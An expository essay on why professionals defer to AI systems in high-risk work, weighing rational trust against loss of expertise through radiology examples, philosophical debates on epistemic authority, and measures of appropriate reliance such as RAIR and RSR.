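# Deference to AI in high-risk work: rational trust or loss of expertise

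## What deferring to an AI means, and the two explanations of it

Deference to AI means accepting an AI system's verdict in place of one's own, or without forming one. Doctors do it when they sign off a diagnosis that software suggested, lawyers when they cite cases that a chatbot listed, and engineers when they ship code that a model wrote. Researchers disagree about why people do this and what effects it has. One explanation is that the systems are often more accurate than their users, so accepting their output is sensible. The other is that people are losing the skill to judge for themselves, or never acquire it. This worry is common within the professions. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measured worry rather than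 actual loss of skill, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills.

### One scan and one suggestion

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and grades it "probably benign" on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI's grade, shown beside the image, is "suspicious", and she changes hers to match.

Whether the radiologist deferred depends on why she changed her grade. If the AI's mark led her to recheck part of the image she had skipped, and she now sees the lesion, the new grade is her own judgment, made with some help. If she saw nothing new and changed it because the AI is usually right, she deferred. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) gave reasons for each change they made. When they changed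 a grade, they cited a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A radiologist can also defer without ever disagreeing with the AI, by looking at its grade first and never forming her own view. Nobody can detect this from the records, which show two matching grades.

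Reliance is how often the radiologist follows the AI. Researchers look for it where the two disagree, because agreement doesn't show whether she followed the AI or her own judgment. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They distinguish it from reliance because trust influences what people do but doesn't determine it. The radiologist may trust the system and skip it because opening it takes too long, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she still has sixty scans to read. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also lists saving time and reducing workload among the things that drive reliance. Behaviour can even be the opposite of what an attitude would suggest. In an experiment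 by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

Reliability is how often the AI is right on a stated kind of case. A system might be right on 95% of scans of fatty breast tissue but 70% of scans of dense tissue, where tumours are harder to see. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the case at hand. Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A radiologist who trusts the system equally on every scan may be right about its average reliability but still trust it too much on dense tissue and too little on fatty tissue. Lee and See also ask whether trust attaches to particular functions of a system, and whether it changes when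 conditions do, for example after a software update.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), reviewing research on how people use automation, had already named the two ways of getting reliance wrong. They called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of a useful system "disuse". They used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in it. Disuse, they argued, commonly comes from false alarms, because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. For example, if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a system flags 80% of those and 5% of everyone else, it raises about 5 true alarms and 50 false ones. A radiologist who learns to ignore its alarms is right that most are false, but will miss cancers as a result. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a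 study of examinations of the gullet for early cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases.

The radiologist relies on the AI appropriately if the evidence she has at the time favours it, even if its suggestion turns out to be wrong. She overrelies when she follows it more than that evidence warrants.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats an expert as someone who meets an absolute standard, being better than most people in the community at some subject. An epistemic authority is someone or something in a substantially better position than a particular person to get the answer right. The same software can therefore be an authority for a trainee but not for a consultant, even though it performs identically for both. This superiority has to be real, but Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden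 Understanding*, report that people hand hard judgments to whatever they *perceive* as more capable than themselves. When that perception is wrong, they defer to something that is not an authority for them.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a trainee fails to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, and from "mis-skilling", where a trainee absorbs the AI's mistakes into her own reasoning. A deskilled radiologist and a never-skilled one may score the same on a single test without the AI. Greengrass predicts that the deskilled radiologist would improve faster with retraining, because people relearn a skill faster than they learn it for the first time. This prediction still needs testing in clinics.

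### The two explanations

Both explanations are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck, contains elements of each. Managers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working and to take over when it isn't. But an operator who only watches stops practising. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new setting in a few moves, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators become inexperienced ones by monitoring a machine that works. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. She also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators,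 which later generations could not be expected to have. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

She bases most of this argument on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, and did no experiment of her own. The argument has lasted because she accepts that the machine is better and still identifies a problem.

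On the rational-trust explanation, the radiologist follows the AI because she has good evidence that it is right more often than she is on this kind of scan. Medicine has such systems, or at least systems that improve their users' performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results are a strong reason to use the system in the clinic, but they don't show why a radiologist accepted a particular suggestion, which she might have done because it was late in the day and she was tired.

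In the loss-of-expertise explanation, lost skill can be either a cause or an effect of deference, and people confuse the two. People may defer because they can no longer judge, or they may lose the ability to judge because they defer.

The usual evidence that loss of expertise causes deference is that less skilled readers follow bad advice more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists at three levels of experience AI suggestions, some of them wrong. By Sánchez's account, the inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the very experienced went from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers' accuracy still fell too far for missing skill to be the full explanation. The inexperienced readers also hadn't lost expertise, because they had yet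 to learn it. A simulation with residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), is further evidence against loss of expertise as the cause. When residents had graded the scan correctly and the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. One could reply that choosing a treatment plan is a separate skill, which the residents perhaps lacked.

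Bainbridge's operator illustrates the explanation in which loss of expertise is an effect of deference, and the driver who relies on GPS is an everyday example. Romańczyk, who led a study of AI in colonoscopy, told Fortune (2025) that what he saw resembled the change in drivers who switched from paper maps to satellite navigation, and called it the "Google Maps effect". He was guessing at the mechanism, since his team had collected no data on why it happened.

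Loss as effect is compatible with rational trust. Rational trust explains why the radiologist accepted the verdict, while loss as effect describes what accepting verdicts does to her over the years. Similarly, drivers follow GPS because it works, and forget the roads as a result.

Loss of expertise, as a cause of deference, addresses the same question as rational trust, but both explanations can be true because whether it is rational to defer depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person. Suppose the radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 90% of the time and the AI 88%. She has no general reason to defer. After some years of relying on the AI, her accuracy falls to 82%, while the AI's stays the same. The AI is now the better judge, and deferring to it is sensible. Someone who measured both only at that point would correctly find a rational user with a better tool, but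 would miss the loss of skill that gave her a good reason to defer.

There are four combinations, depending on whether reliance follows reliability and whether skill is lost. Two of the examples below are real, and two continue the radiologist's story.

| Does reliance follow reliability? | Is skill lost? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The radiologist reads every scan alone first, then gives way to the AI on the kinds of scan where it has the better record |
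| Yes | Yes | People use calculators and get slower at mental arithmetic |
| No | No | Lawyers file a brief with six case citations that a language model made up, though they know how to look up a case |
| No | Yes | The radiologist, who has stopped reading alone, accepts the AI's verdicts on images from a new scanner that nobody has tested it on, and can't see its errors |

The calculator and lawyer examples come from Ibrahim and colleagues. They explain that people don't much mind relying on calculators because the tool is highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. It also helps that calculators aren't going away. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, a loss that would matter even if the system had never made a mistake.

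### What each explanation predicts

If the rational trust explanation is right, reliance should follow the AI's reliability case by case. The radiologist should side with the AI more often on fatty tissue than on dense tissue, and rely on it less if an update makes it worse. But she can only respond to differences she has some way of knowing about. If the manufacturer had published only a single overall accuracy figure, a sensible radiologist might follow the AI at the same rate on everything, and so might one who had stopped thinking. Following the AI at a uniform rate therefore counts against rational trust only if evidence of the differences was available. One good decision doesn't prove much either, because, as Greengrass notes, a person can be right to accept or reject the AI by accident.

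If expertise is being lost, unaided performance should fall. Without the AI, a radiologist should read scans worse than she did before she had it, and a trainee should read them worse than earlier trainees did at the same stage. Only tests without the AI can show this, because good assistance hides a decline in skill. Lenharo reports such a drop among Polish endoscopists, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The loss could be a cause of heavy reliance on AI or an effect of it. Weak unaided reading should come before heavy reliance if the loss is a cause, and after it if the loss is an effect.

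A study that tests one of these predictions does not settle the other. Evidence that radiologists follow a good system more than a bad one does not show how well they would read scans without either system. Nor is a decline in their unaided skill evidence that they were foolish to use the system.

### What makes a domain high-risk

The calculator case is no longer reassuring when errors are severe, slow to appear or impossible to undo, and diagnostic errors can be all three. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. A tool that prevented even a modest share of those errors would spare many people, and refusing to use it would leave some of them to be harmed. High stakes make it more harmful to misjudge when to defer, but they aren't in themselves a reason not to defer.

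Delay causes a different problem because it removes the feedback people learn from. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end, where a few loads are enough to learn how far to trust the prediction. Errors on a ship can have worse consequences. Lee and See recount that when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. Learning how far to trust an AI is harder still for a radiologist. In the AI-supported arm of MASAI, 1.55 women per 1,000, or roughly one in 645, had a cancer that surfaced between screening rounds. Some of those tumours were visible on the scan and others grew later. A radiologist could accept several hundred "normal" verdicts in a row before one of them turned out to be a cancer, long after she had forgotten the image, and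 by then finding the mistake may no longer help the patient.

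## When it is rational to accept a more reliable source's verdict

The radiologist can't wait years for her own mistakes to come to light, but she may be able to use a record that other people have compiled. Suppose her hospital has tested the AI on thousands of scans like the ones she reads, and found that it is right 90% of the time while she is right 75% of the time. According to the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities, if a source is right more often than she is on some kind of question, she can lower her error rate to the source's by always adopting its answers. If she adopts only some of them, her error rate will be between the two. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces the argument to Joseph Raz, who wrote about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief.

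Suppose she and the AI each classify 1,000 scans as benign or suspicious, and their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to err on a scan the AI gets wrong than on any other. Both are right on 675 scans and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 300, where the AI is right 225 times and she is right 75 times. If she always follows the AI, she gets 900 scans right. If she insists on her own verdict in 60 of the disagreements out of pride, with no evidence that she is more likely to be right in those cases than in the others, she should expect to lose 45 correct answers and gain 15, for a total of 870.

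The argument assumes that she can't tell which disagreements are the 75 she would win. Sometimes she can.

### What her confidence adds

Suppose an AI's verdict on a scan is A and a radiologist's is B, and that A and B were equally likely before anyone looked. The AI's accuracy favours A by 9 to 1, and the radiologist's favours B by 3 to 1. Because their errors are independent, she can multiply the odds for A (9 to 1 and 1 to 3), which gives 9 to 3, or a 75% chance that A is correct. If she has only the two verdicts to go on, she should accept the AI's.

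But her 75% is an average over scans where the lesion is plain and scans where she is close to guessing. Suppose she is 95% confident in B on this scan, and her confidence is calibrated, meaning that 95% of the verdicts she gives with that much confidence are right. Her judgment now favours B by 19 to 1. The combined odds of A to B are 9 to 19, so B has a probability of about 68% and she should keep her own verdict. The break-even point is 90% confidence, the AI's accuracy. If the AI also reported a calibrated confidence, and it was 99% for A, the odds would be 99 to 19 and she should again accept the AI's verdict.

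A radiologist who knows when she is likely to be right can do better than the AI alone. Suppose she is right on 95% of one half of her scans and 55% of the other, and knows which half each scan is in, while the AI is right on 90% of both. If she keeps her own verdict on the first half and takes the AI's on the second, she gets 92.5% right. Raz held that a person can reach an authority's level only by letting its judgment replace her own completely. That is true of bare verdicts, which don't show when each source is more reliable, but this radiologist does better than the AI by deferring on only half the scans.

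Calibration alone doesn't guarantee the gain. Suppose the AI in the example is instead right on 99% of the scans she finds easy and 81% of those she finds hard, which still averages 90%. Out of 1,000 easy scans, she is wrong on 50, and the AI corrects nearly all of those, while it wrongly contradicts her on only nine or ten of the 950 she has right. When the two disagree on an easy scan, the AI is therefore right about five times out of six, even though she is 95% confident and perfectly calibrated. If she overrules it on easy scans, her total accuracy falls to 88%, below the AI's 90%.

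Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a much more general result about yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability. Any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into one verdict will, in some situations, be less accurate than the *least* accurate party, unless the rule amounts to always deferring to the same party. Averaging the probabilities can fail in this way, and so can siding with whoever is more confident, as the invented case below shows.

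| Number of scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | AI's probability of cancer | Verdict of whoever is more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Cancer | 90% | 90% | Cancer (right) |
| 10 | No cancer | 90% | 33% | Cancer (wrong) |
| 10 | No cancer | 33% | 90% | Cancer (wrong) |
| 5 | Cancer | 33% | 33% | No cancer (wrong) |

Both sources are calibrated: each gives a 90% probability of cancer to 100 scans, of which 90 show cancer, and a 33% probability to 15 scans, of which 5 do. Each makes 15 mistakes alone. Siding with the more confident source leads to 25 mistakes, because in this example the more confident source is wrong every time they disagree.

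Cases this perverse are unlikely in real clinics, and the theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, not what usually happens. Its exceptions are useful in practice. A party who is both certain and calibrated can safely overrule the other, since no further information could lower a probability of 100%. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Otherwise, a hospital needs either a reason to think the two parties' errors are independent or data on which party was right when they disagreed, and on what kind of scan. It can collect these data only if the radiologist records her verdict before she sees the AI's.

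### Shared errors and unequal costs

Independence is a strong assumption, because a radiologist and an AI may both miss the same faint tumours, especially if the AI learned from radiologists' readings. If her accuracy stays at 75% and the AI's at 90%, but she misreads every scan that the AI misreads, they are both wrong on 10% of scans instead of 2.5%. The AI is then right whenever they disagree, but when they agree they are right only 88% of the time, compared with 96% if their errors were independent. Shared errors thus strengthen the case for following the AI in a disagreement, but make her agreement nearly worthless as a check. In this example, a hospital that paid her to check the AI's readings would catch none of its errors.

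The consequences of a mistake affect what she should do rather than what she should believe. Suppose she works in a clinic where half the patients have cancer, and the AI's verdict is "benign" while hers is "suspicious". By the earlier calculation, the AI has a 75% chance of being right, so the chance of cancer is 25%. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should order the biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven. She should therefore order it here, even if she accepts that the AI is probably right.

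In a screening programme, only 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, so the starting odds are no longer even. If the AI flags a scan and she disagrees, the odds of cancer are 6 × 9 to 994 × 3, a probability of less than 2%, assuming both are as accurate on healthy women as on sick ones. If each kind of mistake is as harmful as before, she should let the patient go home. So a single accuracy figure, even a correct one, is a poor guide to when she should act on the AI's verdict.

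### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski took the track-record argument to require more than giving the better source extra weight. On her view, called preemptionism, an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. The radiologist would still have her reasons but would no longer use them. Lange formulates a version for machines, AI preemptionism, under which a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority the same way. He grants that it is appealing, since an AI in a narrow domain doesn't get tired and can be more accurate than any human authority, but he rejects it.

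The main alternative is the total evidence view, on which a person should add the authority's verdict to her own reasons as a weighty reason. Lange cites Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy as sources for it, though their views differ. Jäger and Dormandy accept that replacing one's own reasons with the verdict is sometimes right, for example when a person is clueless and the source is known to be highly reliable. Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016), argues against any policy of always adding or always replacing.

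Both views lead to the same verdict in the basic example, but with different confidence. The preemptionist radiologist ignores her own factor of 3 and is 90% sure of A. The total-evidence radiologist keeps it and is 75% sure, which matches how often the AI is right in such disagreements. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a radiologist should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above one in six. The preemptionist, who puts that chance at 10%, therefore sends the patient home, while the total-evidence radiologist, who puts it at 25%, orders the biopsy.

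A person's own reading also matters when it agrees with the authority's verdict. According to Jäger, Dormandy argues that an authority's belief and one's own independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. In the example, agreement raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1. A preemptionist who discards her own reading remains 90% confident when she is entitled to be 96% confident.

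In reply, the preemptionists Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat* that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done it better. If the AI has already weighed the shadow that worries the radiologist, she would count it twice by weighing it again. Jäger doubts that authorities have usually considered everything the layperson has. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, but gave no reason. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his plan.

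It can be easier to find out what evidence an AI has taken into account. A system that receives only the image can't have considered the lump the patient described or the operation that left a scar, so Constantin and Grundmann's premise fails for that sort of evidence. The premise is more plausible for evidence in the image, but even then the radiologist's reading may add something, because two readers of the same image can make independent mistakes. Whether it does depends on how her errors correlate with the AI's, which a hospital can measure.

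They have a separate answer for cases that a layperson can check for herself. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and the layperson sees nothing in a clear sky, she may trust her eyes, because the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority even when the layperson does see the comet. This is a fair objection to the definition, but the two sides agree about what to believe. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower preemptionism, on which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and the practical dispute is over which cases those are.

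### Whether an AI can be an authority

These arguments were about people, and some philosophers deny that they apply to AI. The answer depends largely on whether an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate, or must only be in a better position to supply the truth. According to Lange, Rico Hauswald takes the second, functional approach and has argued that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Zagzebski's theory leaves room for AI authorities, since an authority on her account may be an object or even a strategy, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

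Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that a language model can't be an authority because it can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to their institute's summary, *New Publication*, they allow AI systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think denying expertise misses the point, because an AI could be a source of authority without being an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI testimony, classes Hauswald among those who revise existing concepts to fit AI, and argues that these revisions do little to answer the important questions.

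This last complaint seems right about the radiologist's accuracy. The odds are 9 to 3 whether or not the AI has beliefs, just as a thermometer is worth consulting even though it has no intentions. Mizrahi's point about accountability matters instead for deciding who has to answer to the patient if the verdict is wrong.

### Lange's rule

Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view with a default. A user should defer to an AI that qualifies as an authority, and should withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

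- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI, as when the images come from a new type of scanner.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same error.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as the patient's lump.

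The AI first has to qualify as an authority, and Lange thinks few current systems easily do. They would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when one of the four circumstances holds. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come close. The AI also has to be sufficiently more reliable than the user. In Jäger's example, a source that is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

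The rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange's presentation suggests. He defines deference as integrating the AI's output with one's own reasons, but when none of the exceptions applies, the rule is simply to defer. Preemptionists can also accept most of the exceptions. Thomas Grundmann, a preemptionist, allows a layperson to reject an authority's outrageous claim because other authorities disagree or because it contains a logical mistake. Only the exception for novel evidence lets users weigh their own reasons about the scan. That exception doesn't cover a radiologist who has no evidence the AI lacks but is 95% sure of her reading. By the earlier arithmetic, she should overrule the AI if their errors are independent.

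Lange's case against full replacement rests on three objections to preemptionism that he thinks are more serious for AI. One is opacity, since users see an impressive record but no reasoning and come to assume the AI has considered everything. But patients rarely follow their doctors' reasoning either, and Lange agrees with Durán and Jongsma, two philosophers of medical AI, that trust depends on reliability rather than transparency. A preemptionist can add that the 90% already includes the AI's mistakes. Opacity is a real problem when the radiologist has to decide whether this scan is one of the exceptions, because she can't tell whether the AI accounted for the scar or misclassified it as a tumour.

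Entrenchment is harder to answer. Lackey originally worried about people raised among fanatics, who will choose fanatics as their authorities and, if they follow preemptionist principles, will have no reasons left for correcting them. Jäger points out that if an authority has to be *actually* better placed, fanatics don't count as authorities. That saves the definition but doesn't help someone inside the community, who can't tell fanatics from real authorities. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because AI systems shape what people see and don't show the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, that people use to spot a failing expert. The claim about hesitation is too general, since some systems report a risk estimate, and a calibrated estimate serves the same purpose. His worry about what people see is more serious. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial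 Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as curating the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. Someone who gets most of her information through a model may also depend on that model for evidence against it.

Another objection is that a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has nothing to fall back on if the output is wrong. Zagzebski answers that replacing one's reasons doesn't mean ignoring them. The radiologist could write down her own reading and then act on the AI's. This would meet the objection and produce the joint data that Peng and colleagues call for, but only if she keeps making readings she doesn't expect to use, and she may not see the point.

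### Whether the rule protects skill

Lange claims that his view has the further advantage of keeping experts from losing their competence. He argues that because deference can always be withdrawn, experts "must remain sufficiently active" to notice when it should be. He first writes that the view "helps mitigate" what he calls expertise atrophy, but in his conclusion he writes that it "avoids" the problem.

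The argument shows that experts need their skill to apply the rule, but not that applying the rule will preserve the skill, and Lange offers no evidence that it does. Bainbridge's operators had to be ready to take over too, and being ready gave them no practice at doing so. Most of the exceptions call on abilities other than spotting tumours. The radiologist can identify a domain mismatch by reading the manufacturer's documentation, and a conflicting authority by reading a colleague's report. To notice novel evidence, she has to know the patient. In all other cases the rule is to defer, and these cases will become more common as the AI improves. Unaided detection fell among the Polish endoscopists after AI was introduced, so a rule meant to prevent such a loss needs testing.

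A trainee is right less often than the radiologist and has fewer reasons of her own that the AI has missed, so under the rule she should defer almost every time. That is correct if accuracy on today's scan is all that matters. Jäger argues that accuracy isn't the only thing to want from an authority. A good teacher wants her pupils to see where their reasons went wrong, and so to understand the subject, rather than just replace their reasons with her conclusions. The track-record argument is only about who is more likely to be right about this scan, not about how the trainee will read scans in ten years.

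Lange could repair his claim by requiring users to form and record a judgment before they see the AI's. But this would be a rule about practice, justified by the value of keeping the skill rather than by how users should weigh evidence. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides for a University of Stuttgart talk, openly takes a similar approach. It argues that, whatever is true of human experts, AI advice calls for a total evidence view because only this view can secure meaningful human control.

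### How a novice can know which source to trust

The discussion so far has taken the 90% figure for granted, but someone has to establish it, and a person who needs an authority usually can't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, without using any opinions of her own about the subject. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and past track records.

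Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she can't check their technical premises. She can still infer which expert knows more from who rebuts whom and how readily, but Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can seem to know more than they do. A language model's fluency is an even less reliable sign of knowledge, since the case citations it invents can read as smoothly as real ones.

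Agreement seems more promising, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose source X believes a hypothesis H, and then source Y turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If the two probabilities are equal, Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of X. The evidence from both sources together is then exactly as strong as the evidence from X alone, however many such followers are added. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The inequality is still a useful test for AI. If a lawyer checks one chatbot's answer with a second that runs on the same model, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so their agreement should add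 very little to her confidence.

Bias is often easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of non-profit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital has the same reason to be wary of an accuracy figure that comes only from the company selling the AI system.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can check it even if she can't judge the expert's answers when they are given, because some answers become plain to her later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a proposed car repair can see whether it gets the car running again. If someone keeps getting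 such answers right in advance, and there were too many possible answers for luck to explain it, the novice can conclude that this person has real expertise. She can then extend some trust to the people that expert trained or vouches for.

This extension is riskier with machines. Someone has to test each new version of a validated AI again, because the old version has not examined and passed it as a teacher would a pupil.

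How much expertise this testing needs depends on the question. Anyone can see whether a car starts. To find out whether a "suspicious" scan showed cancer, the hospital needs a biopsy and a pathologist to read it. For a "benign" scan, it may need years of follow-up. In principle, the radiologists could become worse at reading scans without destroying this evidence, as long as the pathologists kept their skill and somebody kept the records. The radiologists' trust in the AI would still be rational, since it would rest on other people's competence.

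Some questions have no outside check because expert judgment is the only standard, such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous or whether an engineer's design leaves a sensible margin for conditions that may never arise. People can measure an AI's accuracy on these questions only by comparing its answers with the judgment of competent lawyers or engineers. If those experts had come to rely on the AI, it would appear more accurate as their judgment became less independent, and they could no longer tell a reliable system from one they had learned to agree with. A second AI could make the comparison, but someone would first have to establish that it doesn't share the first one's errors. The rational-trust explanation therefore depends on some people keeping their expertise. The person who defers doesn't need to be one of them, but she needs a reason to believe that they still have it.

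## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

Even a radiologist with good grounds for trusting an AI may follow it on scans it has misread. Counting how often she agrees with it won't reveal this, because she would have reached many of the same conclusions alone. Most experiments therefore use the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists developed to study human advice. Participants give their own answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer.

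Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design. They leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, and for the rest they calculate:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

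Underreliance is failing to switch to right advice, and overreliance is switching to wrong advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the AI's right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. Either measure can be misleading alone, because someone who always switches has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The examples may just have made people follow the AI more.

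A simple check is to add RAIR and RSR. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%, for a total of 100%. Someone with a higher total follows right advice more often than wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it most. With the verdict alone, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so participants switched to wrong advice (28.1% of the time) almost as often as to right advice. The researchers nevertheless took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%. These participants switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice (30.5% of the time), which suggests that they were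 somewhat better at telling the two apart.

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the reliance being measured. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, and that answering first may reduce overreliance. The design also can't capture the deference of a radiologist who looks at the AI's grade first and never forms her own view. The researchers suggest predicting what participants would have answered on their own, using data from people who worked without AI, but this too would only approximate their judgment.

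### The problem of hindsight

Many researchers define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues used this definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study in which 46 people distinguished colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. The definition is convenient because researchers need only the correct answers to apply it, but participants don't have those answers when they decide.

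In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) use the term "outcome-graded reliance" for definitions that count following an AI's advice as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. They argue that this judges people by luck, and ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly. They also imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

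Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when a person should *expect* it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow it, and this holds even if the AI turns out to be wrong. What to expect depends on what the person knows. A photographer may trust a camera's automatic exposure in general but override it in snow, where it often fails. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives may accept its positive verdicts and examine only the negative ones.

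In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers showed participants a selection on which it was right only half the time. They didn't tell participants its accuracy. If a participant had known the 86% figure but not about the selection, following the AI every time would have been sensible on that evidence, but it would have given her an RSR of 0%.

The researchers accept that nobody is likely to score 100% on both measures, since some AI errors follow no pattern. They instead call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Even this standard is too strict when the AI is far better than the person and she can't spot its errors. The best she can do then is always follow the AI, which means she only matches its performance.

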